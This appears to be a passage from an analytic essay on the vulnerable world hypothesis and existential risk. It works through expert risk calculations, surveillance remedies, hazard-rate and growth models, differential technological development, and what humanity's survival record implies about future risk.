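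Nielsen thinks it is reasonable, up to a point, to infer that Earth is safe because nature would already have started any catastrophe that was easy to start. By similar reasoning, lightning would have lit the sand long before any chemist did. But billions of years of random mixing have tried only a minute fraction of the ways molecules can combine, whereas someone who understands the molecules can search in the right place. Humans have built hydrogen bombs, for example, which chance never assembled on Earth.

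### Why physics alone does not settle it

Nielsen first thought that whether recipes for ruin exist depends only on the laws of physics and a civilisation's level of technology. He gave up this view because the same thing can be deadly in one setting and manageable in another. Whether a virus causes a pandemic depends partly on how much immunity people already have. Fire is far less dangerous where there are fire-resistant materials, fire brigades and building codes. These defences are expensive. *Which Future?* (Nielsen 2026) reports that the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety as of 2014.

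The colour of a ball in Bostrom's urn, meaning how dangerous a technology is, depends partly on when people discover it and what they have discovered already. Bostrom partly allows for this. He says a vulnerability can close once protection becomes affordable, and he recommends developing protective technologies before the dangerous ones.

By 2026 Nielsen had come to think that "how vulnerable is the world?" was a better question than whether the hypothesis is true. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten humanity with extinction. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable share of the world's resources. He thinks that with bioengineering, smaller groups can now plausibly cause world-changing destruction at much lower cost. He also rejects the idea that people are bound to invent everything in a fixed order. There are so many possible technologies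 that people will never invent most of them, so the institutions that guide research help determine which dangers people meet. His greatest worry about artificial superintelligence is that it could uncover recipes for ruin ten or a hundred times faster than human scientists, while many defences would still have to wait for institutions to change.

Nielsen concedes that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual sense. It concerns every technology people might ever invent, so no number of harmless inventions would refute it. A cheap invention that wiped out humanity would refute the friendly alternative, but nobody would be left to record the result, and one such disaster would not prove that it had been nearly inevitable. He replies that evidence can still make the hypothesis more or less plausible. Fire, nuclear explosions and pandemics all surprised people who had no way of predicting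 them. This is a fair reply, but it yields no probability, and a government would need at least a rough one to act on the hypothesis. In practice governments have to judge one technology at a time, often with only experts' calculations to go on.

### Two calculations

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist in the American atomic bomb project, wondered whether a nuclear explosion might be hot enough to start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the sea. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations, which indicated that it would not. The first test, in July 1945, confirmed the calculations. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller explained the reasoning in a 1946 Los Alamos report. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their finding that energy losses to radiation "always overcompensate the gains due to the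 reactions".

For the reaction to spread, colliding nitrogen nuclei would have to release energy faster than the hot air lost it. But electrons in very hot air radiate energy quickly, and because air is transparent to this radiation, most of it escapes without heating the next layer. Where the three physicists were unsure of a quantity, they chose a value that exaggerated the danger, and the losses still exceeded the gains. The margin narrowed at extreme temperatures, which only bombs far larger than any then planned could produce. Even with bombs of that size, they expected the electrons to lose enough additional energy to light to stop the reaction. They cautioned, in a passage Bostrom quotes, that the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, so more work was highly desirable.

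In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. According to Bostrom, the scientists had calculated a yield of 6 megatons (six million tons of TNT), with a range of 4 to 8, but the bomb yielded 15. Its fuel contained two forms of lithium, of which lithium-6 made up 40 per cent, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. The designers had assumed that the rest, lithium-7, would contribute nothing, but it supplied more of the energy than lithium-6 did. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Castle Bravo* (2017) reports that fallout was far above what scientists had predicted. It poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

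Nielsen is glad that the physicists were wrong about the lithium and right about the nitrogen. Two cases cannot show how often experts make such mistakes, but they show what a margin of error can leave out. The range of 4 to 8 megatons allowed for uncertainty about the reactions in the calculation, but not for a reaction that the designers had wrongly dismissed. The work on the atmosphere was designed more safely, because the physicists looked for the worst case rather than the most likely result. That approach protects against many wrong numbers, but much less well against a process that nobody has thought of.

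The risk of a disaster therefore includes the risk that the reassuring calculation is wrong. Suppose experts calculate a chance of one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that their reasoning is seriously flawed, in which case the chance of disaster would be one in a hundred. The total risk is 0.999 × 10^−9 + 0.001 × 0.01, or about 1 in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the calculated figure. Nearly all of this risk comes from the possible flaw, so repeating the calculation to more decimal places would hardly reduce it. People using a different method might find the flaw, or a small experiment might reveal it. The designers could learn from their mistake at Bikini, though it terribly harmed the islanders, but nobody would have survived a mistake about the atmosphere.

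These cases do not justify ignoring experts, because people without the relevant knowledge can do worse. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the American armed forces at the end of the Second World War, called the atomic bomb project foolish and said the bomb would never go off. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry, and said he spoke as an expert in explosives.

Even a sound estimate may not stop people in a race. Bostrom supposes that the wartime physicists had found a 1 per cent chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and that settling the matter would have taken another ten years. The project's leaders would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first, and more accurate physics would not have removed that fear.

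### Watching everyone and governing every state

Bostrom considers four ways of making a vulnerable world safe. One is to stop developing technology. He thinks a complete halt is unrealistic and that the permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe, though he favours avoiding particularly dangerous lines of research. Another is to change people's motives, which would do little against weapons that anyone could make. Suppose the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could be anywhere from one to a million, with each power of ten equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers would then lower the chance of devastation by only about 5 percentage points, because a factor of two is small on a scale that covers six powers of ten.

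He puts more weight on preventive policing and global governance. To protect against easily made weapons, states would have to watch everyone closely enough to stop an attack while someone was still preparing it. He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software classifies what the wearer is doing, and officers investigate anything suspicious. Domestic surveillance would do little to prevent a nuclear first strike, because the state itself would be the attacker. Preventing one would take a global authority that could make every state disarm and accept inspections. Severe global warming would also require a global authority, but not tags, since governments can punish polluters after the fact. A disease that one person could release might require both surveillance and a global authority, because any country that refused to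 monitor its citizens would endanger all the others.

These institutions would take years to build, and Bostrom thinks a new discovery might give only days or hours of warning. He therefore considers building the surveillance system in advance and leaving most of it unused. This would create what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", a system that a later government could switch on for its own purposes.

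A system able to suppress any forbidden act could keep its operators in power permanently. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* adds that malicious people would have a strong reason to seek jobs in the surveillance service, and that governments relying on a single defence might neglect the others. As a reader of another critique, *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, commented, Bostrom himself discusses the dangers of his remedies. He acknowledges that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, that government might never permit the experiments that would reveal something better. He suggests designing the system to work only with the permission of several independent parties. He also argues that a careful project started in calm times might prevent a worse one started in a panic.

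Bostrom's low threshold for devastation weakens the case for these remedies. Survivors could rebuild after a disaster that killed 15 per cent of humanity, but a world tyranny with near-perfect surveillance might never end, in which case it could count as an existential catastrophe. Someone who accepts the main version of the hypothesis would still have to weigh the chance of a terrible but temporary loss against that of a permanent one, and Bostrom leaves that comparison open.

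Ćirković fears that surveillance would also create more of the people it is meant to stop. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who is persecuted in China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is not evidence of how large the effect would be, but even a moderate one would matter. If oppression doubled the number of determined attackers from 8,000 to 16,000, the police would have to halve the share they missed to keep the risk the same. Ćirković would rather reduce radicalisation and map possible technologies in advance, so that people could avoid discovering those that civilisation could not survive. Such a map might also help attackers, and Bostrom warns that studying risks can spread dangerous information.

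Nielsen hopes for surveillance designed to limit what the watchers can learn. For example, a company that makes DNA might screen encrypted orders for dangerous sequences without reading the rest of a customer's work. He admits that nobody yet knows how to build a whole system that guarantees this. Bostrom suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks for staff in certain laboratories and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored suppliers. These measures would cover only some of the possible dangers, perhaps only for a time, but they would not require anyone to wear a surveillance tag.

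## If a solution exists, will it arrive in time?

Even an effective vaccine is useless if it comes a year after a plague has killed everyone, so protection against any new threat has to be ready before the catastrophe. The chance of surviving until protection arrives depends on how dangerous each year is and how many dangerous years there are.

### Adding up the yearly risk

Suppose the hazard rate is 0.2 per cent a year and never changes. The chance of surviving 500 years is 0.998^500, or about 37 per cent. Over 2,000 years it is about 2 per cent, and it eventually tends to zero. If the rate instead starts at 0.2 per cent and falls smoothly, halving every 50 years, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 87 per cent. If it starts at 1 per cent and halves at the same pace, the chance is about 49 per cent.

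The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use the general rule behind these figures. In slightly different symbols, it is:

*S* = e^(−*R*), where *R* = ∫₀^∞ *h*(*t*) d*t*

Here *h*(*t*) is the hazard rate at time *t*, and *R* is the cumulative risk, which is the area under a graph of the hazard rate. *S* is the chance that the catastrophe never happens. If the rate starts at *h*₀ and halves every *T* years, the area is *h*₀*T*/0.693. With a starting rate of 0.002 and a halving time of 50 years, *R* is 0.144 and *S* is 0.87. (If the rate stayed level for 50 years at a time and then dropped by half, *R* would be 0.2 and *S* would be 0.82.)

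Because the starting rate and the halving time are multiplied together, cutting either by half has the same benefit. If the rate stays at 1 per cent for 50 years before it begins to fall, the chance of surviving indefinitely drops from 49 to 29 per cent.

The annual risk of catastrophe can also keep falling for ever, but too slowly to prevent one. Suppose it starts at 0.2 per cent and drops to half of that after 50 years, a third after 100, a quarter after 150, and so on. Civilisation would have a 79 per cent chance of lasting 500 years and a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million, but the yearly risks would add up without limit, so catastrophe would eventually come.

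### Will richer societies buy enough safety?

This arithmetic gives no reason to expect the hazard rate to fall. *Existential Risk and Growth*, an early draft by one of the two economists (Aschenbrenner 2019), offers a possible reason, which is that people's priorities change as they get richer.

In the draft's model, people divide their labour and research between consumption and safety. Safety covers everything from pollution control to arms treaties and laboratory equipment. The hazard rate is proportional to *C*^ε/*H*^β, where *C* is total consumption, *H* is total safety output, ε measures how strongly consumption raises the risk, and β measures how strongly safety lowers it. With Aschenbrenner's illustrative values of 0.4 for ε and 0.3 for β, doubling consumption raises the hazard rate by 32 per cent, doubling safety lowers it by 19 per cent, and doubling both raises it by 7 per cent.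 With these values, an economy that always spends the same share on safety becomes more dangerous as it grows.

But the share may change as people get richer. A second yacht adds much less to a rich person's life than a second meal adds to a hungry person's, and the rich person has a more comfortable life to lose. Economists use a number, γ, to measure how quickly extra consumption loses value. If consumption quadruples, an extra pound is worth a quarter as much as before when γ is 1, and an eighth as much when γ is 1.5. When γ is above 1, giving up a tenth of one's income reduces wellbeing less as income grows, while the life it protects becomes more worth having. Richer people will therefore give up a larger share for safety, even if they care little about the distant future. Aschenbrenner's simulation discounts future wellbeing by 2 per cent a year, which gives almost no weight to anyone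 living in 500 years.

When ε is moderately larger than β and γ is above 1, the hazard rate can rise while people are fairly poor and fall once they are rich. Economists have proposed the same pattern for pollution and call it an environmental Kuznets curve. Aschenbrenner offers it as an explanation for Sagan's time of perils, since people may have become able to destroy themselves before becoming rich enough to pay for protection. Whether growth saves or dooms them depends on the values:

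| Effect of consumption on risk, compared with that of safety | Fixed share spent on safety | Best possible spending, γ below 1 | Best possible spending, γ above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker (ε < β) | Survival possible | Survival possible | Survival possible |
| Somewhat stronger (ε > β) | Catastrophe certain | Catastrophe certain | Survival possible |
| Much stronger (ε far above β) | Catastrophe certain | Catastrophe certain | Catastrophe certain |

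The boundary of the bottom row depends on how productive research is. In this model, a larger population means more researchers, which raises output per person. Let *r* be the percentage by which output per person eventually rises for each 1 per cent of population growth. Catastrophe is certain if (ε − β)/β is greater than *r*. Aschenbrenner cites a plausible range for *r* of 0.5 to 2. If ε is 0.75 and β is 0.45, the ratio is 0.67, so catastrophe is certain at the bottom of that range and survival is possible at the top.

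Nobody knows which row describes the real world. Aschenbrenner could not find good data on safety spending. He reasons that both the danger and the share spent on safety seem to have grown over the past century, which suggests that ε is larger than β. Most empirical estimates put γ above 1, which is encouraging. But he found the bottom row "surprisingly possible" because research seems to be getting harder.

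### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that anyone who expects a lasting fall in risk needs an independent argument for it. The time of perils hypothesis is the strong claim that existential risk has recently risen, will soon drop almost to nothing and will then stay there. People usually say the present is dangerous because technology has become so powerful. But future technology will be more powerful still, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will keep rising.

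The risk would also have to fall soon. If it stays at 20 per cent a century, humanity has a 64 per cent chance of lasting two centuries but only an 11 per cent chance of lasting ten. The risk would also have to fall a long way. If it then settled at 1 per cent a century, humanity could expect to last about another 10,000 years, which is short compared with the millions of years Sagan had in mind.

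Thorstad is unconvinced by Sagan's own reasons for hope. Sagan wanted people to become wiser, but did not explain why they would, or how far wisdom would reduce the risk. Settlements on other planets would protect against asteroids, but a ship could carry an engineered disease to Mars. Thorstad cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six from all causes and one in 10,000 from natural ones. On those figures, removing every natural danger would hardly change the total risk.

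He considers Aschenbrenner's model probably the best argument for a time of perils, but he has three doubts about it. First, in the model, risk comes from consumption, while the people most worried about extinction fear technologies such as engineered diseases, which could become more dangerous even if nobody consumed more. Second, safety research can create dangers of its own, since a system for pushing asteroids away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Third, the hopeful results depend on people dividing their resources in the best possible way, but a country that pays to protect the whole world gets only part of the benefit, so each has a reason to leave the work to others.

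Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 paper largely answers the first doubt by making technology itself the source of danger. People could consume as much as the technology level, *A*, but they choose to consume only a fraction of it, *x*. They give up the rest by banning risky processes or paying for protection such as pandemic detection. The hazard rate is proportional to *A*^α*x*^β. In the paper's simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people take the whole gain as consumption, the hazard rate doubles. If they consume no more than before, *x* halves and so does the hazard rate. They could also consume 41 per cent more without changing the hazard rate.

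Survival then requires β to be larger than α, because otherwise people could put every gain from technology into safety and still not reduce the risk. It also requires γ to be above 1, so that people become willing to give up consumption for safety. In the simulation, technology grows by 2 per cent a year and γ is 1.5. At first society gives up nothing, and the hazard rate rises. Eventually society gives up so much that consumption grows by only about 0.8 per cent a year, while the hazard rate falls by about 0.4 per cent a year, halving roughly every 170 years.

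This imaginary world has about a 65 per cent chance of surviving from the present onwards. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the inputs to give a hazard rate that is about 0.1 per cent today and peaks about 25 years from now, so the result is not a forecast. A comment under the forum post *existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* criticises the earlier model on related grounds, saying that much of its result comes from assuming that safety research reduces risk exponentially and fast. No data yet show that safety research has this effect.

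Thorstad's third doubt remains. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that bad policy could reduce or even reverse the benefits of growth, and they cite other researchers who think present policy is far from the best. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which reviews such models, notes that a lack of coordination could stop the risk from falling. Rivalry may be a harder obstacle than neglect. In a forum discussion of the 2019 draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one participant objected that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous weapons however much they consume. A rich country that wants to be safe from war may conclude that it needs more missiles. The model treats the world as a single careful decision-maker spending on safety, but Wiesner and York were writing about two superpowers, each of which endangered the other by arming to protect itself.

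### Why protection comes late

Even a society that wants protection has to invent it, agree on it and install it. The Canadian political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon calls this difficulty an "ingenuity gap", the shortfall between the ideas a society needs to solve its problems and the ideas it supplies. By ingenuity he means practical instructions for arranging both physical things, such as machines, and social ones, such as markets, courts and treaties. He counts an idea as supplied only once a society puts it to use.

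Homer-Dixon argues that societies need more ingenuity as they become more complex and events move faster. The supply may not keep up, because some problems are scientifically hard and interest groups may block reforms that would cost them money. A water shortage, for example, increases the need for good institutions, but it can also set farmers against cities and make those institutions harder to build.

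Deutsch could accept nearly all of this, since he too thinks people fail because they learn too little too late. But Homer-Dixon draws attention to how fast people supply ideas, which Deutsch's principle leaves open. The ingenuity gap is a weak concept in one respect, because nobody has a good unit for measuring ingenuity. It is easy to say after a society fails that it had too little, so the concept is more useful for finding where a response stalled than for predicting whether it will succeed.

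David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, identified a further reason for delay in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could easily change it, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. His example was the car. In the first decade of the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the worst thing about cars was the dust they threw up from unsurfaced roads. People could have planned towns differently then, but nobody knew enough about the harm cars would do to ask for that.

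The risk from a dangerous invention lasts until people have discovered the danger and replaced the invention. Suppose it takes 40 years to discover that an invention could cause an existential catastrophe and another 30 to replace it. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.2 per cent a year, the chance over those 70 years is about 13 per cent. At 1 per cent a year, it is about 50 per cent. Better science would shorten the time to discovery but might not speed up the replacement.

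The dilemma is a tendency, and people have sometimes escaped it. Before anyone had built an atomic bomb, when stopping was still possible, Teller and his colleagues worried that one might ignite the atmosphere. Collingridge wanted people to choose technologies whose faults show up quickly and are easy to correct, and to avoid depending completely on any one of them, rather than try to foresee everything. This is good advice for most inventions, but it offers less protection against one whose first fault is fatal, or one that nobody can alter afterwards. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives an example of the second kind. If a very powerful AI system's values became fixed before the discovery that growing consumption raises existential risk, the system might underestimate that risk and take no measures against it.

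### Who pays for safety?

Some protection arrives quickly because companies lose money without it. A customer who gets an electric shock from a toaster is unlikely to buy another from the same company. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen calls this market-supplied safety, and he thinks it works well when the harm is immediate, is easy to trace, and falls on the customer.

Nielsen's best example is air travel. The De Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952, and three broke up in flight within two years because repeated pressurisation had fatigued the cabin's metal. De Havilland strengthened the structure, and other manufacturers learned from its mistakes. Nielsen reports that airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of roughly 50 in the last 50 years, so the risk has halved about every nine years. He sees even the scandal over Boeing's 737 MAX as evidence that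 the system works, because unsafe design cost Boeing billions of dollars.

The market did not do this alone. Governments license aircraft and pilots, and public investigators publish the causes of crashes so that every airline can learn from them. Passengers' demand for safety also has limits. Nielsen once asked the deputy head of safety at a major airline what one change he would make if he could make any. He said he would turn the seats to face backwards, which would be very slightly safer, but airlines won't do it because passengers hate it. Nielsen takes this as evidence of strong market demand for safety in aviation. But it also shows that customers stop demanding more safety once the remaining danger seems small to them, and they may see a low yearly risk of extinction the same way.

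Aviation also had many chances to learn from accidents, unlike an industry whose first accident would end civilisation. A crash can kill hundreds of people, but investigators can examine the wreckage and engineers can fix the same fault in thousands of other aircraft.

Other harms require non-market safety, protection that buyers and sellers have little reason to pay for. Smokers may not become ill for decades, so a cigarette company can profit for years before customers connect the illness with the product. The people who breathe a factory's smoke may never buy anything from it. Nielsen puts asbestos and carbon dioxide emissions in this group and argues that such problems persist unless people build other mechanisms, such as laws or public services.

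Existential dangers have several of these features at once. Most of the people who would lose by extinction are not yet born, so they cannot buy protection. A firm that causes a global catastrophe cannot compensate the victims, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little reason to prevent the worst outcomes. If a safety measure costs a company £10 million and prevents £1 billion of expected harm, only £5 million of which would fall on the company or its customers, the company saves money by leaving the measure out. Growth does not remove this problem, because people may become rich enough to want the protection and still be unable to buy it individually.

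### Bringing protection forward

People can try to make protection arrive before danger by speeding up inventions that protect people and, where possible, slowing down those that endanger them. Bostrom calls this differential technological development.

Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 30 years and a complete defence against it in 50. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent in each year between, the overall chance is about 18 per cent. Bringing the defence forward or delaying the danger by ten years cuts this to about 10 per cent. If all research went twice as fast, the danger would arrive in 15 years and the defence in 25, also leaving a ten-year gap. But if only the dangerous research went twice as fast, the gap would be 35 years and the overall chance of catastrophe about 30 per cent.

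Trammell and Aschenbrenner think that speeding up technology in general usually makes humanity safer in the long run, because if dangerous technologies already exist, stopping progress leaves people exposed to them forever. They imagine a disaster that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk might have been much lower then, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs again, and if this happened often enough, one replay would presumably end in catastrophe. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), a newer version of their paper, they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest cumulative risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

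Their general argument depends on protection speeding up along with danger. In one of their own examples, safety improves on a fixed timetable while dangerous technology accelerates, and the chance of surviving falls to zero. The argument also changes if the danger comes from making discoveries, as in Bostrom's urn, rather than from living with them afterwards. Suppose each of the next 100 inventions has a 1 per cent chance of destroying civilisation at the moment somebody tries it. The chance of surviving all of them is 37 per cent whether people try them over ten years or a thousand, and only leaving some untried would raise it.

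Choosing which inventions to speed up avoids some of these difficulties. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering diseases may reduce the risk of a pandemic more than speeding up or slowing down all research. They also point out that some protections cover many dangers at once. Testing sewage for new diseases can help detect leaks from any number of laboratories, whereas each laboratory needs its own safety equipment. A society that can't predict which disease will escape therefore has good reason to start with sewage testing.

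Nielsen suggests a more ambitious possibility, half in jest. Laboratory space built to contain dangerous airborne germs costs only a small multiple of the price of San Francisco property, both very roughly $1,000 a square foot. Nobody would want to live in such a laboratory, but the comparison suggests that a rich society could afford ordinary buildings in which disease spreads much less easily. Cheaper air filters would be a protective invention in this sense, and it is hard to see how anyone could use them as a weapon.

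Von Neumann would have doubted that people can separate protective research from dangerous research for more than a few years, and Thorstad's asteroid example shows that the same device can be both protective and dangerous. But *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues that several years of differential development could be quite valuable if very powerful AI may arrive soon. At a hazard rate of 1 per cent a year, closing a gap five years earlier avoids a nearly 5 per cent chance of catastrophe.

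The proposal's greater weakness is funding. Drug companies earn little from a vaccine against a disease that does not exist yet, so the market will not pay for most of this work. Governments and charities can use differential development to decide what to buy, but it does not provide the money or make rival countries slow down.

### Does AI speed up both sides equally?

Nielsen writes in his 2024 essay that he would probably leave the risks of technology to future generations if superintelligent AI were not on the horizon, because people have dealt surprisingly well with such problems so far.

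Nielsen's main example of a danger that AI could bring about sooner comes from biology. Researchers want AI models that can design viruses, since doctors already use modified viruses to carry genes into patients. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained a model called Evo 2 on about 128,000 genomes but left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. As a result, the model is very bad at producing human viruses. But the institute released it openly, and Nielsen thinks it nearly certain that somebody could quickly undo this precaution with further training. Medical researchers would have good reasons to do so, because gene therapy needs viruses that can enter human cells and evade the immune system.

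Companies do have reasons to make AI systems behave well. Nielsen gives the example of Tay, a chatbot Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016, which users quickly taught to produce racist abuse. Embarrassments like this encouraged later developers to train their systems more carefully, so the market supplied some safety. But he compares making an AI model safe to making a match safe, and safe matches are not how people brought fire under control. A model that obeys its user perfectly can still help that user discover something dangerous.

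AI can also speed up protection, by designing vaccines or finding faults in a safety system. How much this helps depends on which part of the work is slowest. Nielsen expects superintelligent AI to remove many of today's bottlenecks in science, but he thinks new ones will appear. For example, if AI speeds up the generation of ideas, testing them may become the slowest stage.

A bottleneck in testing would probably slow protection more than attacks. A vaccine has to be safe for millions of people, and somebody has to run trials, build factories and persuade the public to take it. Someone who wants to spread a disease does not need a licence or have to avoid side effects. But attackers also have to test their work, and most would have to do so in secret with few staff.

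Suppose that without AI a new danger takes 12 years to develop, ten for design and two for testing. Protection takes 20 years, ten for design and ten for testing and installation, and nobody starts on it until the danger exists. People are then exposed for 20 years. If AI cuts each design stage to one year and changes nothing else, the danger takes three years and the protection 11, so each danger lasts a little over half as long as before. But if dangers also arrive four times as often, the periods of exposure add up to 44 years in the time that used to bring 20, and some of them overlap. Starting on the protection before the danger exists would reduce the exposure, and so would faster testing. Nielsen expects that robots could collect data much faster than people do, but some observations take a long time however many robots make them.

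## How much does humanity's survival so far prove?

The hazard rate of a catastrophe that has never happened is hard to measure. The obvious evidence is that humans are still here, and von Neumann drew hope from this when he wrote that the species had come through similar tests before. The hope this evidence justifies depends on how long people have faced the danger, and perhaps also on whether anyone would be left to notice a failure.

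### Natural dangers

Humans have survived asteroids, volcanoes and disease for at least 200,000 years. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this fact to estimate the highest plausible yearly chance, μ, that natural causes would wipe out humanity. It assumes that μ is constant, so the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−μ*t*). If μ were 1 in 10,000, humans would have had only about 1 chance in 500 million of lasting 200,000 years, so a rate that high is very hard to believe.

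If the risk of natural extinction were 1 in 87,000 a year, humanity would have had a one in ten chance of lasting 200,000 years. At 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance would have been one in a million. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore consider a rate above 1 in 87,000 unlikely, and one above 1 in 14,000 almost impossible. If humanity's history is counted from the first members of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the rate is probably below 1 in 870,000 a year. That is about 1 in 8,700 a century, close to Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for natural causes.

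The one in ten is the chance that humanity would have survived this long if the extinction rate were that high, which differs from the probability that the rate is that high. Someone with strong independent reasons to expect a high rate could still expect one, but other evidence also suggests the rate is low. Even a high estimate for mammals gives a typical species about a 1 in 560,000 chance of dying out each year. *Homo erectus*, an earlier human species, lasted more than 1.7 million years. Giant volcanic eruptions seem the hardest to reconcile with a low rate, because one estimate puts them at one every 17,000 years, but humans survived the largest of the past two million years, at Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

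The bound covers only dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk. If the rate has varied, the method limits only its average over the whole period, which a recent jump hardly changes. Suppose the annual chance of extinction was zero until 1945 and has been 1 per cent since then. The average over 200,000 years would be about 1 in 250,000 a year, well within the bound, although humanity would have had only a 44 per cent chance of reaching 2026.

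Some dangers are partly natural and partly new. For example, air travel can spread a natural disease much faster than people on foot could. The bound still helps a little with these dangers. Anyone who thinks that natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year must think that modern conditions have multiplied the danger by at least 14, and perhaps by 870. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suspect that human inventions are more dangerous than nature, but they admit that this is much more speculative, because the record of those inventions is so short.

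### Eighty-one years of nuclear weapons

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Applying the same method to those 81 years gives far weaker limits:

| Record | Yearly rate that gives such a record a 1 in 10 chance | Yearly rate that gives it a 1 in a million chance |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, 315,000 years (dated from a fossil in Morocco) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
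| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| No nuclear weapon used in war, 81 years | 1 in 36 | 1 in 6 |

To get an estimate rather than a limit, people often use the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century. Suppose that every year has the same unknown probability *p* that somebody uses a nuclear weapon in war, and that before seeing any evidence every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. For a given *p*, the chance of *n* clear years in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, weights each value of *p* by that chance. The result is a curve of plausibility, (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)^*n*, in which the factor *n* + 1 makes the total equal 1. With *n* = 81, three results follow:

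- The chance that somebody uses a weapon next year is the average value of *p*, which is 1/(*n* + 2) = 1/83, or about 1.2 per cent.
- The chance of *m* more clear years is the average value of (1 − *p*)^*m*, which is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). For another 81 years this is 82/163, or about 50 per cent.
- There is a 95 per cent chance that *p* is below the value *u* for which (1 − *u*)^82 = 0.05. That value is about 3.6 per cent.

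If the annual rate were exactly 1.2 per cent, the chance of another 81 clear years would be only 37 per cent. Laplace's answer is higher because the true rate may be much lower than the average, which would make a long peace much more likely.

The estimate is also very imprecise. By the same calculation, there is a 5 per cent chance that the rate is below about 0.06 per cent and a 5 per cent chance that it is above 3.6 per cent. The world's chance of getting through the next century without nuclear war would be 94 per cent at the lower rate and less than 3 per cent at the higher one.

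Counting in months instead of years still gives about 1.2 per cent for the next year. The starting assumption matters more, because treating every value of *p* as equally plausible means expecting a 50 per cent yearly risk before looking at any evidence. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that gives more weight to values near 0 and 1, cuts the estimate for next year to 0.6 per cent.

The assumption of a constant rate is much harder to defend. In 1946 one country had a handful of bombs, and four decades later two rivals had tens of thousands between them. Suppose the yearly risk was 3 per cent for about the first half of the period and 0.1 per cent for the rest. The chance of 81 clear years would be about 28 per cent. If the safer half had come first, that chance would be almost the same, but the risk next year would be 30 times as high. Both histories contain 81 clear years, so telling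 them apart takes evidence about what happened during those years, such as how close governments came to war and why they stopped.

The calculation also covers any use of a nuclear weapon in war, and most such uses would probably not end civilisation. If one in a hundred led to an existential catastrophe, the yearly risk of catastrophe would be about 0.012 per cent. One in a hundred is only an illustration, and we cannot use the 81 years to check it.

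A longer record would help, but only slowly. After *n* years without a catastrophe, the 95 per cent upper limit on the annual risk is about 3/*n*, so lowering it to 0.1 per cent would take roughly 3,000 such years. The record for engineered diseases is even shorter than the one for nuclear weapons.

For this reason the usual estimates of existential risk rest mainly on judgement, and history provides little evidence for or against them. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, as of March 2026 users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the risk of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent on average. Ord's estimate of one in six over a century implies a yearly risk roughly two and a half times as high. If those yearly risks had applied since 1945, humanity's chance of surviving until now would have been about 95 per cent on the Metaculus estimate and 86 per cent on Ord's.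 Humanity's survival therefore favours the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.1.

### The anthropic shadow

A record of survival might also mislead because nobody would be left to look back on a catastrophe that killed everyone. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that this observation selection effect makes the past look safer than it was. In their simplest model, *P* is the probability that a catastrophe, such as a giant eruption, happens during some past period, and *Q* is the probability that humanity survives it.

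Suppose the chance of an eruption, *P*, is 0.5, and the chance that people survive it, *Q*, is 0.1. Out of 1,000 copies of the Earth, 500 have an eruption, and people survive it on 50 of those. People are then alive on 550 planets, 50 of which have had an eruption. Survivors would find an eruption in one history out of eleven, but the true chance was one in two, or 5.5 times as high. In general, the true chance is (1 − *P* + *PQ*)/*Q* times the share that survivors find.

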